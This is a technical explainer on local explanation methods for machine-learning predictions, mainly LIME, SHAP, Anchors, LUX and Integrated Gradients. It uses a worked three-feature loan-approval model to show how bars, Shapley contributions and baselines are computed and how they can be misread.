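# Output formats and reported properties of local explanation methods for machine-learning models

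## What an explanation of a single prediction contains

A local explanation gives the reasons for one particular prediction by a machine-learning model, such as why a bank's model approved an applicant or why a diagnostic model classified a patient as having flu. *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a global explanation, which covers the model's overall logic and holds for every input. People want local explanations because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to follow step by step. A separate program therefore probes the finished model and returns an explanation short enough to read.

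*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu, then accept or reject the prediction.

### Models, inputs and probes

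Here, a model is a function that takes an input and returns a number. The input consists of features, one for each fact about the case (an income, an age, the presence of a word), and the instance is the input whose prediction is being explained. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", the number is usually a predicted probability, which is the model's own score for a class, between 0 and 1. For problems with several classes, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, instead explain the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. Contributions to a raw score are not in percentage points.

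The predicted probability also doesn't measure how good an explanation is, though people tend to read it that way. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, considers it worth showing to users because it helps them decide whether to rely on a prediction, but adds that it does not directly explain how or why the model made that prediction. An explanation can be wrong about the model's reasons when the probability is 0.99 and accurate when it is 0.51.

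Many tools probe a model only by feeding it perturbations, which are changed copies of the instance, and recording how the output changes. Tools make these copies in different ways. For text, LIME (2016) deletes words, while Anchors, a later tool, replaces words with random ones of the same part of speech so that the sentence stays readable. For a row in a table, Anchors holds some values fixed and takes the rest from real data. These choices affect the result because some copies are inputs that the model would never receive in practice, and Sarpong and Commey point out that its output on such inputs is extrapolation. In credit data, for example, age, tenure and account balance tend to move together, so a copy that changes only one of them may not resemble any real person.

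A tool can use the perturbed copies to build a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one near the instance. LIME's surrogate is a weighted sum of a handful of features, and copies close to the instance count more in the fitting than distant ones. LIME's output describes this surrogate. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) extended the idea and proposed viewing every explanation of a prediction as an interpretable model that approximates the original.

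Some tools also need a baseline, which is a reference input or a set of background data to compare the prediction against. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline on the grounds that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. A neural network has no way to omit part of its input, so they substitute a whole neutral input, such as a black image. Other common choices are an input of all zeros, the population average and a sample from the training data. The base value is the model's output at the baseline, or its average output over the background data.

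Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, which they want authors to report next to the result. The baseline is probably the easiest assumption to overlook, since a chart can look complete without it.

### Three output formats

LIME draws a bar for each feature, whose length is that feature's weight in the surrogate model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each feature a contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. Anchors returns an if-then rule that the instance satisfies. The model predicts the same class for almost all other inputs that satisfy the rule.

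LIME dates from 2016. SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, and Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, followed within months of each other in 2017. LIME and SHAP charts look much alike, but only SHAP's values have to sum to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's settings are rules of thumb, and that under them its weights need not do so.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who also invented LIME, proposed the rule format in *Anchors* because a reader of a LIME bar chart cannot tell which other inputs it applies to. Their example is a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. For a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, and a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will guess the model's prediction wrong. A rule specifies which inputs it covers: if "not" and "bad" both occur, the model predicts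 positive. The rule does not apply to other sentences. Another of their rules, for a model of loans on the Lending Club website, is that if the FICO score (an American credit score) is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan.

Tools such as LORE (2018) and LUX (2021) also return rules. Other formats include counterfactuals, which show a similar input that gets a different prediction.

### A loan model with eight possible inputs

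Take a model that scores loan applications on three yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A is a steady income, B is no missed payments and C is a long account history. The predicted probability of approval is

f = 0.2 + 0.5AB + 0.2C

and the bank approves at 0.5 or more. The product AB equals 1 only when A and B are both 1, so a steady income adds nothing for someone who has missed payments. Three yes/no features allow eight applications:

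| A: steady income | B: no missed payments | C: long account history | f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |

The instance is the applicant in the last row, with A = B = C = 1 and f = 0.9. The background data are the eight combinations, weighted equally, so the base value is 3.4 / 8 = 0.425, which leaves 0.475 of the prediction to explain. If the baseline were the all-zeros application instead, the base value would be 0.2, leaving 0.7 to explain.

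Perturbing the instance by hand lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4 whether it removes the steady income, the clean payment record, or both. The 0.5 difference depends on having both features, so any format that gives each feature its own number has to divide it between them somehow. C's number is easier to assign because C adds 0.2 whatever the other two are. Without C the score is 0.7, which still clears the threshold, so this applicant would have got the loan anyway.

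Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, so nobody needs software to explain this one. It is useful as an example because readers can see all eight outputs and check a bar, a contribution or a rule against them, which is seldom possible with a model that has hundreds of features.

The example is unrealistic in that every combination occurs equally often, so knowing A doesn't help predict B or C. Among real applicants, people with steady incomes presumably miss fewer payments. A tool that treats B as unknown can either draw a value for B regardless of A or draw one from applicants who share the known value of A. Sarpong and Commey note that these two procedures agree only when the features are independent. On real credit data, they can give different contributions for the same applicant.

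### Faithfulness, certainty and a form that software can run

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. It doesn't depend on whether the model is right: if the bank's model approved people for bad reasons, a faithful explanation would list those reasons. An explanation can also sound sensible without being faithful. "The bank approved her because of her long account history" sounds sensible for the applicant in the last row, but we can see from the table that it is false, since she would have scored 0.7 and been approved without that history. Many authors call faithfulness "fidelity". For tools that build a surrogate, Bodria and colleagues describe a measure with that name which compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's on the data used to fit the surrogate.

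Explanation uncertainty is how much the explanation could differ under another sample, another baseline or a retrained model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same survey, lists "uncertainty and stochasticity" among the aspects of an explanation that evaluators should consider, and gives random sampling as a source. Sampling adds no uncertainty for the loan model, because all eight inputs can be tried, but changing the baseline still changed the amount to explain from 0.475 to 0.7.

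An explanation is executable when software can apply it to new inputs without further interpretation. The rule "If A = 1 and B = 1, approve" is nearly executable, since a programmer could quickly turn it into code. A picture of three bars is much further from executable because it doesn't specify what the bars should be added to or the total at which the decision changes.

### A comparison of four tools from 2021

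In *Introducing Uncertainty into Explainable AI Methods*, Bobek and Nalepa looked for the last two of these properties in the output of LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LUX. They trained models on a synthetic dataset with two features, x1 and x2, and used each tool to explain the prediction for the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0. LUX (Local Uncertain Explanations) grows a small decision tree around the instance and returns the matching branch as a rule.

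Bobek and Nalepa found that LIME's display gives some insight into the model's confidence in its prediction but none into the confidence of the explanation. The numbers behind its bars are available, but not as logical rules or an executable model. They reached the same conclusions about SHAP, except that it offers more interactive charts. Anchors returns a rule that runs inside its own framework, but they saw no straightforward way to export it to other rule-based systems. Only LUX provided both a rule that an inference engine (a program that applies rules to facts) can execute directly and a certainty value for that rule. They called its information about the confidence of the explanation "unique with respect to previous frameworks".

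The researchers who compared LUX with LIME, SHAP and Anchors also developed LUX. They contributed to HeaRTDroid, the engine that runs LUX's rules, and to InXAI, the toolkit used for a second, numerical part of the comparison. In that part, LUX's explanations were on average more stable than those of LIME and SHAP when the input changed slightly, but their stability varied much more. The researchers left Anchors out of this part because it produces no feature weights to measure.

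An author's stake in the result does not make the verdicts wrong. Anyone can check whether an output contains a rule or a confidence figure, and one data point is enough for that, though not for showing that one tool explains better than another. The word "unique" is harder to accept because of the paper's own listing for Anchors, which gives the rule "x2 <= 0.29 AND x1 > -0.17" with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.45. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same predicted class as the instance, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. A reader could fairly take 0.96 as a measure of how far to trust the rule.

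"Confidence" has several meanings in this literature. In Bobek and Nalepa's remarks on LIME, "prediction confidence" is the model's predicted probability, which is 0.52 for the point they chose. For LUX, confidence is a certainty value that combines the rule's accuracy with the uncertainty of the data behind the rule, including the model's own probabilities. Alibi's documentation page *Anchors* describes rules that ensure a prediction "with a high degree of confidence", where "confidence" means something close to precision.

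None of these values measures explanation uncertainty. A tool that returns a rule with a precision of 0.96 might return a rule with different conditions if it ran again on another sample. Neither the precision nor the certainty value in LUX indicates whether this would happen.

### Four reporting states

Yes-or-no verdicts also hide a practical difference. A figure that is missing from a chart may be sitting in the computer's memory, or it may not exist at all. Four states cover the cases:

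| State | What the reader finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | The value is part of the normal output | Precision and coverage under an Anchors rule |
| Computed but not displayed | The software has the value, but the chart leaves it out | The error of LIME's surrogate on the perturbed copies |
| Field provided but usually empty | The output has a named place for the value, with nothing in it by default | Upper and lower bounds in SHAP |
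| Absent | There is neither a value nor a place for one | An if-then rule in LIME or SHAP |

LIME fits its surrogate by minimizing a weighted error, so every run involves a measure of how far the surrogate departs from the model. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that one can estimate faithfulness from the same perturbed copies and show the estimate to the user. Two years later, when they introduced Anchors, they wrote that LIME's explanations "give no indication of how faithful they are". Both statements hold because LIME computes the error but doesn't include it in the picture shown to the user.

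According to SHAP's documentation, the object that holds an explanation has fields named "lower_bounds", "upper_bounds" and "error_std", which all default to "None", meaning no value. An empty field is therefore not evidence that the software checked the uncertainty and found none worth reporting.

A state applies to a single property, so one tool can have properties in different states. Anchors, for example, displays its precision, but its listing doesn't show how the conditions would vary under a new sample. The way to get missing information also depends on the state. The recipient of a LIME chart can ask the sender for the surrogate's error, which the sender can quickly provide if they kept the run. Filling an empty bounds field in SHAP requires more computation and access to the model. If the output has no rule, someone has to derive one and test it against the model.

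## Reading feature-importance bars

In a LIME chart for one row of a table, each bar shows the surrogate's weight for a value or a range, such as "income > 52,000". In the notebook version, bars on the right count towards the class named above them and bars on the left count against it. In the copy of the package's source code on uithub, the charting function prints the absolute value of each weight, rounded to two decimals, so the numbers next to the bars have no signs. Anyone who copies them into a spreadsheet has to add minus signs for the bars on the left.

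### How LIME computes the weights

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the package's default procedure for numerical features. The LIME reference documentation gives the default settings and the treatment of categories. Together they describe these steps:

1. LIME cuts each numerical feature at the quartiles of the training data, which makes four bins with about a quarter of the training rows in each. Categories, including yes/no features, keep their values.
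2. It creates 5,000 perturbations. For a numerical feature it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value inside it, from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. For a category it draws each value as often as that value occurs in the training data.
3. It runs the model on every perturbation and records the predicted probability.
4. It recodes each perturbation as ones and zeros. A feature gets 1 if it is in the same bin as the instance, or has the same category value, and 0 otherwise. The instance itself is therefore a row of ones.
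5. It gives each perturbation a weight, using an exponential kernel, a function that shrinks the weight as more features leave the instance's bins.
6. It selects the features that will get bars, ten at most by default.
7. It fits a weighted sum of those features by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the aim in general terms. Among the simple models g, LIME looks for the one that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the model f near the instance and Ω measures how complicated g is. For a table, the package fits the selected features by minimizing

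Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here xᵢ is the i-th perturbation, and zᵢⱼ is the 1 or 0 that it received for feature j. The weights β₁, β₂ and so on become the bars, while the intercept β₀ gets none. The size of the ridge penalty, λ, is 1 by default. The kernel weight is

πᵢ = exp(−mᵢ / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.75√d

where d is the number of columns, mᵢ is the number of features on which the perturbation has left the instance's bin, and ν is the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), which is slightly larger than the documented value.

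The sixth step, feature selection, can leave an influential feature without a bar because it keeps only as many features as the user requests. Ribeiro and colleagues selected features with the Lasso, a regression method that sets some weights to exactly zero. The LIME package still offers that option, but its default method depends on the number requested. For six or fewer, it adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest weights.

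The default kernel is also less local than the name LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) suggests. With ν = 0.75√d, a perturbation that falls outside the instance's bin on every feature still gets 0.41 of the full weight, regardless of the number of columns d. With ten numerical columns, a typical perturbation shares two or three bins with the instance, and the chance of sharing all ten is about one in a million. So nearly all the inputs used to produce such a chart differ from the instance on most features. LIME also samples each feature separately, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, the perturbations don't reflect even strong correlations in the training data.

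### What a bar measures

The surrogate's inputs are all 1 or 0, so each bar shows how much the surrogate's prediction falls when a feature's value leaves the instance's bin, changing the input from 1 to 0. A negative bar means the prediction rises.

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the values that the weights approach as the number of perturbations grows. For a very wide kernel and p bins per feature, the weight of feature j approaches

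βⱼ = p / (p − 1) × (average of f inside the instance's bin − average of f overall)

The overall average includes the instance's own bin. The factor p / (p − 1) corrects for this, so the result is the average inside the bin minus the average outside it. The formula for other kernel widths rearranges to the same difference, with the kernel weights applied to both averages.

A bar is different from a slope. Take a model whose score rises by 0.01 for every year of age, with training ages spread evenly from 0 to 100. The slope is the same for everyone. The quartile bins have average ages of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. For someone in the top bin, the average age outside it is 37.5, so the bar is 0.01 × (87.5 − 37.5) = 0.50. The bar is 0.17 in the next bin down, and −0.17 and −0.50 in the two lower bins. A negative bar for a 30-year-old means that people in that bin score less, on average, than people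 outside it, even though the score rises with age.

LIME runs the loan model with incomes from other bins and varies the applicant's other features at the same time. It never runs the model without an income, so a bar doesn't measure the effect of deleting a feature.

### The bars for the loan model

The loan applicant has A = B = C = 1, so "same value as the instance" means 1. The calculation below weights all eight inputs equally and leaves out the ridge penalty. LIME's kernel would change the numbers.

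The four applications with a steady income (A = 1) have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.55. The four without one average 0.30, so A's bar is 0.25. B enters the formula in the same way as A and also gets 0.25. For C the averages are 0.525 and 0.325, which gives 0.20. The intercept is 0.075, the value that makes the surrogate's average equal the model's average of 0.425. The whole surrogate is

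g = 0.075 + 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.20C

The surrogate predicts 0.775 for the applicant, where the model gives 0.9. It is off by exactly 0.125 at all eight inputs, too low when A and B are both present or both absent and too high when only one is present. A weighted sum cannot reproduce the rule that A and B count only together, so it gives each half of the 0.5. The surrogate also gets two decisions wrong. For an applicant with a long history and only A or only B, it predicts 0.525, which is enough for approval, but the model gives 0.4 and the bank refuses.

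LIME measures the fit with R-squared, which scikit-learn's `sklearn.linear_model.Ridge` page defines as 1 − u/v, where u is the sum of the squared errors and v is the sum of the squared differences between the model's outputs and their average. For the loan model, u = 8 × 0.125² = 0.125 and v = 0.455, so R-squared is 0.73, which is a first, limited indication of faithfulness.

If the user asked for only two bars, LIME would keep A and B and drop C. The bars for A and B would stay at 0.25 each, the intercept would rise to 0.175, and the chart would not show that a long account history adds 0.2 to every application.

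### Subtracting a bar from the predicted probability

Bobek and Nalepa advise readers to interpret each bar as a change in the model's predicted probability. In their example, the model predicts a probability of 0.52 and the feature x2 has a bar of 0.14, so they expect the probability to fall to 0.52 − 0.14 = 0.38 if x2 is removed.

The advice closely follows the README in LIME's own repository, where the example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. Without the words "Host" and "NNTP", according to the README, the probability of atheism should be "0.58 - 0.14 - 0.11 = 0.31". (That sum is actually 0.33. A blog post in the same repository has 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12, which does come to 0.31, and reports that the model's own probability ends up close to it.)

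This reading fails on the loan model. Subtracting A's bar from the prediction gives 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, which implies that the applicant would still get the loan without a steady income. The model actually gives her 0.4 in that case, and the bank refuses. Half of the 0.25 error arises because the bars describe the surrogate, which predicts 0.775 for the applicant rather than 0.9. Subtracting from 0.775 gives 0.525, which is still 0.125 too high because the surrogate misses the interaction between A and B.

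The subtraction does work for C, since 0.9 − 0.20 = 0.7, which is the model's output without a long history. It also happens to work when A and B are both switched off, where 0.9 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.4. Anyone who tried only those two cases would wrongly conclude that the method always works.

A's bar shows that, across the inputs tried, applications with a steady income scored 0.25 higher on average than those without. To learn how this applicant's score responds to a change in her income, someone has to change it and run the model again. That takes one extra call to the model, compared with the 5,000 that LIME has already made.

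### What the package returns and what it shows

According to the LIME documentation, the function that fits the surrogate returns the intercept, the list of weights, R-squared and the surrogate's prediction for the instance. Most users instead call "explain_instance", which returns an explanation object, and then use that object to produce a list or a chart.

The source code shows that the object stores all four in dictionaries with one entry per class, so a user who has saved the result as "exp" can read them directly. LIME explains class 1 by default, so the commands below end in [1].

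| Value | Loan example | How to read it | Shown in the notebook chart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A 0.25, B 0.25, C 0.20 | exp.as_list() | Yes |
| Model's predicted probability | 0.9 | exp.predict_proba | Yes |
| Intercept | 0.075 | exp.intercept[1] | No |
| Surrogate's prediction | 0.775 | exp.local_pred[1] | No |
| R-squared | 0.73 | exp.score[1] | No |

LIME therefore computes the last three values but does not display them. The simpler picture from "as_pyplot_figure", which people often paste into documents, also omits the model's probability and shows only the bars and a title. If a user sets "verbose=True" when creating the explainer, LIME prints the intercept, the surrogate's prediction and the model's prediction (labelled "Right"), but not R-squared.

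The LIME repository was last changed on 25 July 2024, according to a May 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms' *Lime* page. A benchmark script in the repository still averages "score" as if it were a single number, so "exp.score" may work without the class in brackets in older releases.

If the chart includes every feature that LIME selected, the reader can add the intercept and the bar values to get the surrogate's prediction and compare it with the model's. In the loan example, the surrogate's prediction is 0.075 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.775, which differs from the model's by 0.125. A reader with only the chart can't make this comparison, because the chart omits the intercept. The explanation object has no field for the kernel width or the number of perturbations, so the person who ran LIME has to record them separately.

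### How the settings change the bars

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's weights settle around fixed values as the number of perturbations grows. Their theorem does not guarantee this for LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations, because its formula requires more than ten trillion even with only three features and four bins. The evidence for the default comes from their experiments, where 100 runs of LIME on the same instance gave weights that clustered around the predicted values. The remaining variation between runs is part of the explanation's uncertainty.

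They also found that the default ridge penalty hardly matters with 5,000 perturbations. For the loan model, the default penalty would lower A's bar by about 0.1 percent. A penalty of 1,000 would cut the bar by more than half.

The kernel width matters much more when features interact. With ν as the only setting that changes, the limit formula gives these values for the loan applicant:

| Kernel width | Weight of a perturbation with one feature changed | Bars for A and B, each | Bar for C | Surrogate's prediction | R-squared |
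|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.893 | 0.94 |
| 1.30 (default for three columns) | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.809 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.775 | 0.73 |

All three rows describe the same model and applicant. C's bar is the same in each because C adds 0.2 to every application. A's bar grows as the kernel narrows because a narrower kernel gives more weight to inputs where B is still 1, and A makes a difference only for those inputs.

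The bar for a feature the model uses can even disappear. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, showed that changing one parameter can remove important features from the explanation. Their later paper showed that a weight can also cancel to zero in the default version at certain kernel widths. A small change to the loan model would produce this effect. Suppose a steady income added 0.2 for people with no missed payments and subtracted 0.3 for everyone else. It would add 0.2 for our applicant, but its bar would be −0.05 with a very wide kernel, −0.01 at the default width, zero at a width of 1.11, and 0.14 at a width of 0.5. So a bar near zero is weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. It is safer to infer from a bar well away from zero that the model uses the feature, because Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that an unused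 feature gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

Binning also affects the bars. In the age example, a 74-year-old falls in the third quartile bin and a 76-year-old in the fourth, so their bars are 0.17 and 0.50, although the model's scores for them differ by only 0.02. A 76-year-old and a 99-year-old get the same bar. Switching from four bins to ten, an option in the package, lowers the bar for a 78-year-old from 0.50 to 0.28. These effects occur even with a linear model and don't depend on chance or the kernel.

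The result can be worse for models whose output jumps at a threshold. Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone older than 87.5 and 0 for everyone else. Half of the ages that LIME draws from the top bin lie above the threshold, so everyone in that bin gets a bar of 0.50 in favor, including an 80-year-old whose score is 0. Decision trees contain many such thresholds, and Garreau and von Luxburg concluded that LIME produces artifacts that may mislead for models of this type. They were more positive about linear models, where the bars are proportional to the model's coefficients, with a factor that depends on the bins.

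For categorical features, the bar also depends on the training data, because LIME samples each value at its training frequency. If 80 percent of past applicants had a steady income instead of half, the bar for B would rise from 0.25 to 0.40 (with equal kernel weights), even though the model's formula would be unchanged. B counts only when the applicant has a steady income, and more of the perturbations would include one. Anyone comparing bars from two branches of the bank would need to know whether LIME had used the same training data for both.

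### Text, images and other LIME charts

For text, LIME treats each word as a feature and by default deletes every occurrence of a word at once. The output has a bar for each selected word and a copy of the text with those words highlighted, in stronger color for larger weights. Because LIME actually deletes words, reading a bar as the amount to subtract from the prediction if the word were removed comes closer to describing what LIME did. This reading still fails when one word's effect depends on another, as with "not" and "bad".

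For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and hides some of them, by default filling each hidden patch with its own average color. It makes 1,000 perturbations instead of 5,000. The usual output is the picture with up to five patches marked, by default only those that support the class. The explanation object still contains the weights, but the picture shows no numbers and no evidence against the prediction.

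Several other packages wrap LIME, and their charts may use different settings. InterpretML calls the original package and draws the result as horizontal bars. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the kernel width to 25 for tabular data. With three columns, this width makes the kernel almost flat and gives the last row of the table above. According to DIANNA's documentation, the function returns an array of explanations, so the caller doesn't receive the object that holds R-squared and the intercept.

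The *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* page for PiML, a toolkit for interpretable models, describes a chart that gives each feature a "Weight", which is the regression coefficient, and an "Effect", which is the feature's contribution for this particular input. The bars show the effects, which depend on whether the user centers the data. Centering, the default, subtracts each feature's average first. In PiML's example, a model predicts bike rentals for a record taken at 11 am. The hour has the largest bar without centering but a negligible one with it, because 11 am is close to the average hour in the data.

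## Reading additive contributions from a baseline

PiML's centered bars measure each feature from its average in the data. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) extends this idea to models that are not weighted sums, and its contributions add up to the difference between the base value and the prediction. Integrated Gradients also divides the difference between a baseline output and the prediction among the features, but it calculates the contributions differently and is used mainly for neural networks.

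For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average. Take the earlier model whose score rises by 0.01 for every year of age, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 100. The base value is 0.50, a 76-year-old gets a contribution of 0.26 and a 74-year-old gets 0.24. LIME's bars for the same two people were 0.50 and 0.17, because LIME sorts ages into bins. (The 2017 paper gives the linear model's intercept as the base value, but the sum comes out right only with the average prediction.)

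### The Shapley formula

SHAP takes its formula from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together. Here the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the prediction minus the base value. With d features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The number of features in S is |S|. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others take values from the background data. So v of the empty set is the base value, and v of the full set is the prediction.

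The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features join one at a time in random order. A feature's contribution is therefore the change it makes when it joins, averaged over all possible orders.

Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software for arbitrary models usually samples them, which adds sampling error to the contributions. Tree models allow faster exact algorithms.

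### The contributions for the loan model

With the eight applications as background, the averages for the applicant with A = B = C = 1 are:

| Features revealed | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.425 |
| C | 0.525 |
| A, or B | 0.55 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.65 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Revealing A first raises the average from 0.425 to 0.55, a change of 0.125. Revealing it after B raises it from 0.55 to 0.80, a change of 0.25. C makes no difference to either change. Putting the four possible sets into the formula, in the order none, B, C, then B and C, gives

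φ_A = ⅓ × 0.125 + ⅙ × 0.25 + ⅙ × 0.125 + ⅓ × 0.25 = 0.1875

B gets 0.1875 by the same calculation. C adds 0.10 in every order, since half the background already has a long account history. The total is 0.425 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0.10 = 0.9.

Income and the payment record get equal shares of their joint effect because each comes before the other in half of the orders in which features can be added. Whichever comes second gets the larger change, since the first has made it useful. The equal split comes from Shapley's symmetry requirement, not from the model. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) states this requirement as a rule that two players who add the same amount to every group must receive the same payout.

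As with LIME, subtracting a feature's contribution from the prediction does not give the score the applicant would get without that feature. Subtracting steady income's contribution of 0.1875 from 0.9 gives 0.7125, but the applicant would score 0.4 without a steady income. The contribution is an average over cases where the payment record is known to be clean and cases where it isn't.

Some software gets these numbers with less computation. ModelOriented, which publishes explanation packages for R, describes a scheme that switches the features off one by one in a random order, then back on in the same order. For the order A, B, C, the average goes from 0.9 to 0.65, 0.525 and 0.425 as the features are switched off, then to 0.55, 0.80 and 0.9 as they are switched back on. A changes the average by 0.25 on the way down and 0.125 on the way up, so its contribution is the mean of the two, 0.1875.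 One pass down and up gives exact values for any model whose features interact at most in pairs, as they do here. If three or more features interact together, the software has to repeat the pass with other orders.

### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Lundberg and Lee claim three properties for SHAP values.

Local accuracy means that the base value and the contributions add up to the prediction. Game theorists call this property additivity, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), and others call it efficiency.

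Missingness means that a feature absent from the instance gets a contribution of zero. For example, a word that doesn't occur in a sentence gets zero. The property doesn't constrain the contributions for tabular data where every column has a value. Missingness is easy to confuse with the null player property, one of Shapley's requirements, which gives a feature zero if adding it to a set of features never changes v.

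Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever the other features are, its contribution must not be lower in the second. If the bank changed the term 0.5AB in its formula to 0.6AB, A's contribution would rise from 0.1875 to 0.225. A method without this property could give income a smaller contribution after the bank had made income count for more.

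Only Shapley's formula has all three properties, as Lundberg and Lee proved by adapting older results from game theory. Their Kernel SHAP method computes Shapley values with the kind of regression that LIME uses, but replaces LIME's kernel with a new one. For three features, the new kernel gives equal weight to all sets of one or two features, and infinite weight to the empty set and the full set. The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the base value and the prediction exactly. LIME's surrogate has no such constraint, which is why it could miss the loan applicant's score by 0.125.

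The uniqueness proof holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning that someone has already decided what the model receives in place of the hidden features. Two analysts can therefore use the one formula with all three properties and still get different contributions if they choose different background data.

### The baseline is part of the answer

Here is the same applicant and the same model with four baselines:

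| Compared with | Base value | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight applications, equally weighted | 0.425 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| A background where 80% have a steady income | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Applicants who already have A = B = 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| The single application 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

In the second row, B's contribution is three times A's, although the formula treats them identically. A steady income no longer distinguishes the applicant from most people in the background. A contribution therefore depends both on how unusual a value is and on what the model does with it.

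The third row explains why she scored higher than other applicants with a steady income and no missed payments. Those two features, A and B, get zero because everyone in the comparison has them. She would have been refused if she had lacked either one, so a zero here doesn't mean the model ignores the feature.

The contributions in the last row (0.25, 0.25 and 0.20) equal LIME's bars under equal weights, but the match is a coincidence of this model. The charts would still mean different things, because SHAP adds the three numbers to a base value of 0.2 to give 0.9, while LIME adds them to an intercept of 0.075 to give 0.775.

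None of these baselines is wrong. Someone explaining an approval to the applicant might compare her with all applicants, or only with those the bank refused. A statement such as "steady income contributed 0.19" is incomplete unless it specifies the baseline.

Sarpong and Commey call the rule for hidden features the value function, and consider it often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based explanations. Some shortcuts change the value function. Replacing the background with one average row saves time, but Lundberg and Lee justify this by assuming that the model is linear. According to PyPI, the Python package index, SHAP's version for deep networks uses a distribution of background samples where the older method DeepLIFT used one reference value. SHAP can also reduce a large background dataset to a sample. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record that version 0.52.0, released on 28 May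 2026, logs a message when this happens, so users of older versions may not know which rows their base value came from.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients compares the instance x with a single baseline input x′. It moves from one to the other in a straight line and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the instance. The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at each point on the line between them. Integrating it over α gives the average slope, and multiplying that by the change in the feature's value from baseline to instance gives the feature's contribution.

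A slope measured only at the instance would be unreliable, as a simple example from Sundararajan and colleagues illustrates. A model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method based on that slope alone would give x no credit, even though the output depends entirely on x. Integrated Gradients gives x the full 1 because the line from the baseline of 0 to 2 includes the rising part.

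To apply the method to the loan model, we have to let A, B and C take values between 0 and 1, even though no real application has such values. The baseline is 0, 0, 0, and α is the fraction of the distance travelled along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The slope with respect to A is 0.5B, and B equals α along this line, so A gets the integral of 0.5α from 0 to 1, which is 0.25. B also gets 0.25, and C gets 0.20. These match the Shapley values for the same baseline, but the two methods don't always agree.

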